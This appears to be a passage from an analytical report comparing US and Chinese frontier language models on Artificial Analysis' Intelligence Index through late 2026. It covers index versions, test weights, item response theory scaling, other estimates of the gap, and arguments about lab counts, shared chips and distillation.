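Alibaba followed in August with Qwen3.8 Max, which scored 56, ten points more than its predecessor. Its GDPval-AA rating rose by 468. On its September pages, Artificial Analysis converts this rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. With that conversion, the gain alone would add about 4.7 points to the index, nearly half of the improvement. The model took 64 steps per task, up from 14 for its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. So part of the progress came from taking more steps on each task, which costs more and takes longer.

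Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (July 2026) counts six labs with a model above 50 and treats reaching 51 as joining the frontier. The two Chinese labs among them are Moonshot, with K3, and Zhipu, with GLM-5.2 (51). Claude Fable 5 led with 60, so this implicit threshold is almost the same as the ten-point rule, and it gives the same count of two.

The best Chinese models reached their high point in August, when Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 60, matching July's top score. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu achieved this solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. The September versions then lowered GLM-5.3's score by 16 points and Kimi K3's by 13, but Claude Fable 5's by only 10.

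K3 had done well on two of the tests that Artificial Analysis added in September, so its losses probably came from elsewhere. Possible sources are the harder command-line test and CritPt. Chinese models had been far behind on CritPt in April, and its weight rose from 6 to 10 per cent.

### Who left and who joined

01.AI and Baichuan, which each passed at least one rule in early 2025, have no model among the 201 entries of May 2026. Both had already turned away from competing on general-purpose models a year earlier.

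Xiaomi and Meituan, a food-delivery company, moved in the other direction. Both had been outside the main group of developers in the second China report, according to BestHub. Xiaomi was near the frontier in April and May 2026 but not in July, when MiMo-V2.5-Pro was 18 points behind. Meituan entered the ranking but never got close; its small model LongCat Flash Lite scored 24 points. Two other newcomers scored higher but were also far below the bars: InclusionAI, which belongs to the payments company Ant Group (38), and the telecoms operator China Mobile (36).

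The large technology companies did worse than their 2025 estimates. In May 2025, the estimated scores for ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent were between 84 and 89 per cent of the leader's. A year later, their measured scores were 56, 48 and 69 per cent, respectively. These are different models on a harder index, so the comparison can't prove that the estimates were too high. Moonshot, whose 2025 score was also an estimate, rose from 83 to 89 per cent. Still, the scores available for 2026 don't confirm the places of three of the labs that made the 2025 count look large.

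### Models that the index cannot reach

To test a model, Artificial Analysis has to send it thousands of questions automatically, either through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) or by running the model's weights. If a company offers its best model only inside its own app, or only to selected customers, that model gets no measured score. Without an estimated score for that model, the company is either missing from the ranking or listed with a weaker model.

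This favours labs that release weights, because any hosting company can then offer the model. But an API is enough for a model to get a score. Kimi K3 got its score of 57 before Moonshot released the weights.

ByteDance is the lab that the count most likely understates. Its only entry in the May 2026 ranking is Doubao Seed Code, a model for programmers, so its 34 points are best read as a minimum for what the company could build. Huawei's Pangu, which was already hard to test in 2025, is not in that ranking.

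## Since October 2026: the rebuilt index and other measures of the gap

On version 4.3 of the index, the best Chinese models were nine points behind the leader in late September 2026. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, cut the gap to three points by late October. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on 27 October. Kimi scored 46 on it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, a gap of 12 points.

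With the leading model at 58, the ten-point rule requires a score of 48 and the 80 per cent rule requires 46.4. Kimi met neither threshold, with 79.3 per cent of Claude's score, but both scores are rounded and the exact figures might put it just over the second. No other open-weight model came close. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash each scored 32, four points below Claude Haiku 5.5, the lowest tier of Anthropic's current range.

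The gap had widened further by early December. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a commentary on why US models are ahead again, the AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) lists the scores under version 5.0.2 of the index, a minor update. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both had 62, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12th with 47. Kimi's score was 72 per cent of the leader's and below both bars, which were then 55 and 52.

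Kimi was also the highest-ranked Chinese model, open or closed, so including the ranked closed models from Alibaba and ByteDance does not change the result. No Chinese lab was near the frontier under either rule. At least one had met the 80 per cent rule at every earlier date in the count, even December 2024.

### What version 5 measures

Version 5 has nine tests, and office work, coding, science and general ability each make up a quarter of the weight. Artificial Analysis marks a test as private if developers can't see its questions or its answers.

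| Test | Weight | Private | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Yes | 91 office projects that end in finished files |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Yes | 657 workflows across business software |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | No | 100 questions about long PDF documents |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Yes | 132 code changes to real open-source projects |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | No | 66 command-line tasks |
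| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | No | 70 scientific research tasks on the command line |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Yes | 40 research problems in physics |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Yes | 3,000 factual questions, with credit for not inventing answers |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | No | 1,000 questions from a refined Humanity's Last Exam |

Private tests make up 60 per cent of the index, up from 45 per cent in version 4.3. Tests that let the model use tools make up 70 per cent. FrontierCode is unusually strict. It tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's change, and a single serious fault reduces the score for that attempt to zero. GDPval-AA, which had the largest weight in June, is no longer in the index.

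### Where the twelve points came from

A test's share of the gap between two models is the difference in their scores multiplied by the test's weight. Scores for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are available for four of the nine tests. Kimi's FrontierCode score comes from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the index's launch.

| Test | Private | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Share of the gap, in index points |
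|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

These four tests account for about 11.5 of the 12 points. The two models must therefore score about the same overall on the other five, which have half of the total weight.

The scores offer only limited support for one possible explanation of the jump from 3 points to 12, that Chinese labs had trained their models on public test questions and private tests exposed this. More than half of the gap comes from two tests that aren't private. Kimi's largest deficit is on HLE-Diamond, a revision of an exam that has been in the index since February 2025, so Kimi's developers had plenty of time to prepare for it. On the private FrontierCode test, Kimi scored about the same as Google's Gemini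 4 Argon (25.7 per cent), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat both with 28 per cent. Terminal-Bench-Science fits the explanation better, because it is public but new to the index.

Harder agent tasks explain more of it. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, both new in version 5, require long stretches of work with tools, and together they lowered Kimi's score by almost seven points. But Kimi had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 67 per cent, so it isn't weak at command-line work in general. (With 66 tasks, each is worth 1.5 percentage points, so a narrow lead could be luck.) And HLE-Diamond involves no tools.

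The size of the gap also depends on which questions are included. The CritPt subset leaves out 30 of the 70 original problems because seven frontier models had solved them in every attempt. If Kimi can also solve those 30, its deficit would be 9 points on the full set, compared with 16 on the subset.

New US releases probably account for little of the first jump, because Artificial Analysis was comparing the gap under two versions of its index. They account for all of the second, since the release of Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score by seven points between late October and early December, while Kimi's score rose by one.

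Version 5 also widens the gap between a model's scores at its cheap and expensive settings. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort, 11 points below Kimi, and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much per task. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap between low and maximum effort grew from 10 points under version 4.3 to 20. The ranking uses each model's best result, so a company that can afford to let its model work for longer can gain more than before.

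### One scale for old and new models

Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index on the same day as version 5. According to Artificial Analysis, it puts language models on one scale that stays consistent over time, so that models released years apart can be compared. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the same approach for that group's own capability index. The basic formula is

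*p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))*,

where *p* is the model's expected score on a test, *C* is its capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test gets 50 per cent. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided that other models link their tests.

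The formula shows why a gap in points depends so much on the test. If two models have capabilities of 3 and 2, and *a* is 1, they score 95 and 88 per cent on an easy test with a difficulty of 0, a gap of 7 points. On a test with a difficulty of 2.5, the same models score 62 and 38 per cent, a gap of 24 points. On a very hard test with a difficulty of 5, the gap is 7 points again.

A change in difficulty probably doesn't explain the October jump. The leader scored 53 in September and 58 under version 5, so the tests were about equally hard for the best models. More likely, version 5 tests different abilities, in which Kimi is weaker. A single scale can't represent that. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, also cautions that one number cannot fully capture what a model can do.

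Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* charts the Progress Index for the US and China over time, once for all models and once for open-weight models only. Epoch AI's index shows how uncertain such estimates are for individual labs. Epoch AI gives these values for three Chinese models from spring and early summer 2026:

| Model | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Max (Alibaba) | 153.2 | 150.8–160.4 |
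| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | 152.7 | 149.0–159.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 146.9–156.9 |

Each range is about ten points wide, roughly the gap between DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o1 on the same index at the end of 2024. So these data can't establish which of the three labs was ahead, and any threshold through the middle of the group would separate them more or less at random.

### Other measures of the gap

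Other organisations' estimates of the gap for 2026 range from almost nothing to more than half a year. The table lists them alongside the Intelligence Index, with the gap as a share of the leader's score.

| Measure | Date | US lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | May 2026 | 9% |
| Intelligence Index, version 4.0 | 31 May 2026 | 7% (4 points) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
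| Intelligence Index, version 4.1 | July 2026 | 5% (3 points) |
| Intelligence Index, version 4.3 | September 2026 | 17% (9 points) |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | 27 October 2026 | 21% (12 points) |
| Intelligence Index, version 5.0.2 | Early December 2026 | 28% (18 points) |
| Epoch AI | Average over several years | About 7 months |

The 2.7 per cent is from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If it refers to Chatbot Arena ratings, which the previous edition used, it can't be compared with the other percentages, because Arena ratings have no meaningful zero. For a leader rated 1,500, a lead of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, so users prefer the leader's answer around 56 times out of 100, a small but real advantage.

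ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap at an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the year before it began to shrink. Its analysts credited Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with narrowing the gap, and saw Kimi K3 as proof that Zhipu's success was not a one-off. The report also cites LiveBench, a ranking of language models, which may be the basis for the percentages. Bloomberg's figures for May and June are close to those from the Intelligence Index at about the same time.

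In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. The figure appears to continue the Bloomberg series, though the newspaper is state-run and has an obvious interest in reporting a small gap. It predates version 5 and Claude Fable 5.2, but those can't explain the whole difference from the Intelligence Index, which had already shown a gap of 17 per cent in September. The two series showed similar gaps until July, and diverged when Artificial Analysis moved to harder tests.

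Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is the hardest to reconcile with the other measures. 祁 cites its finding that the best Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average, and about four at the closest. Under version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, the top score rose from 50 in January to 61 at the end of May, a little over two points a month. At that pace, the four-point gap in May equalled less than two months of progress, and a seven-month lag would have meant a gap of about 16 points. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI's figure is an average over years, while the May gap comes from a single good month for Chinese labs. The two organisations also use different tests.

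The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, 祁 reports. If the other US leaders sped up by as much, the capability gap for a Chinese lab that stayed seven months behind would nearly double. METR's estimate is very uncertain, though, and covers only one company.

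### Do many labs imply a small gap?

The gap depends only on the best lab in each country, so it has often moved separately from the count, as it did between May and September 2026.

Gul (2026), in the Fortune article *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that a large field could still help the best lab because more companies are trying. Gul describes the US frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. If one or two fail, China still has others. A wide field also makes surprises more likely, since strong models have come from unexpected places, such as a hedge fund and a food-delivery company. Gul doubts that one Chinese company will ever beat the US leaders at everything, and expects different companies to lead in different areas, as ByteDance has with its video generator Seedance.

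The argument about surprise is sound as a matter of probability. If each lab has a 10 per cent chance of a breakthrough in a given year, five independent labs have a 41 per cent chance of at least one, and ten have a 65 per cent chance. The effect on the gap is smaller. If the labs' best scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, the best of five labs is on average 5.8 points above the mean, and the best of ten is 7.7 points above it. Doubling the number of labs therefore narrows the gap by only about two points.

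The history of the index partly supports Gul on single points of failure, because at least four labs have had the best Chinese model since early 2025. But in October 2026 the open-weight field depended on one company. Without Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model would have been 26 points behind the leader instead of 12.

Some of Gul's other evidence is about popularity. Within a year of their launch, Xiaomi's MiMo models accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and Meituan's LongCat 2.0 reached the top three there in June 2026. But customers there also choose by price, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro had about half of the leader's score in September. A smaller LongCat model was already in the May ranking, so Gul is wrong to describe LongCat 2.0 as Meituan's entry into the field.

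### Shared chips and copied answers

The labs clearly aren't independent, although both calculations above assume they are. US export controls limit the chips available to all of them. 祁 argues that this now affects more than a model's initial training. To train an agent, a lab has to let it attempt the same kinds of task repeatedly in simulated software environments, which takes a great deal of computing power. Chinese labs can also study and build on each other's open-weight models, so both good ideas and limitations spread quickly among them.

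If such common causes account for three-quarters of the variation in scores in the bell-curve example, doubling the field from five labs to ten closes the gap by one point instead of two. LongCat 2.0 is some evidence that common causes matter less. Gul reports that Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips, so at least one lab has found a way around the most important shared constraint.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, could tie the labs together more closely. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 accounts, to teams connected with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September it reported a larger campaign of the same kind and began to introduce technical measures against it. 祁 recounts both disclosures and notes that they rest on Anthropic's own investigation and that the Chinese companies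 have not publicly confirmed all the details. Nobody outside those companies can say how much of their progress came from Claude.

For a difficult programming task, the final code is less useful as training material than a record of how a strong model found the problem, tested a solution and recovered from its mistakes. A lab that collects many such records can get good results with less computing power of its own. But labs that learn from the same US model are likely to pick up the same strengths and gaps, and they all lose their source if its owner cuts them off, so six labs that depend on Claude don't have six independent chances to overtake it.

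For 祁, the larger risk is that US labs now use their best models to develop the next ones. When distillation was easy, a better Claude also gave Anthropic's Chinese competitors better training data. If Anthropic can stop distillation and still use Claude to speed up its own research, its lead could become self-reinforcing, and adding more Chinese labs would do little to offset it. 祁 says there isn't yet enough evidence that this has happened.

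The timing is also inconclusive. After Anthropic's September disclosure, the gap under version 4.3 first shrank from nine points to three, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Moonshot had probably collected most of that model's training data before the new measures took effect, so the next generation of Chinese models will be the first real test.
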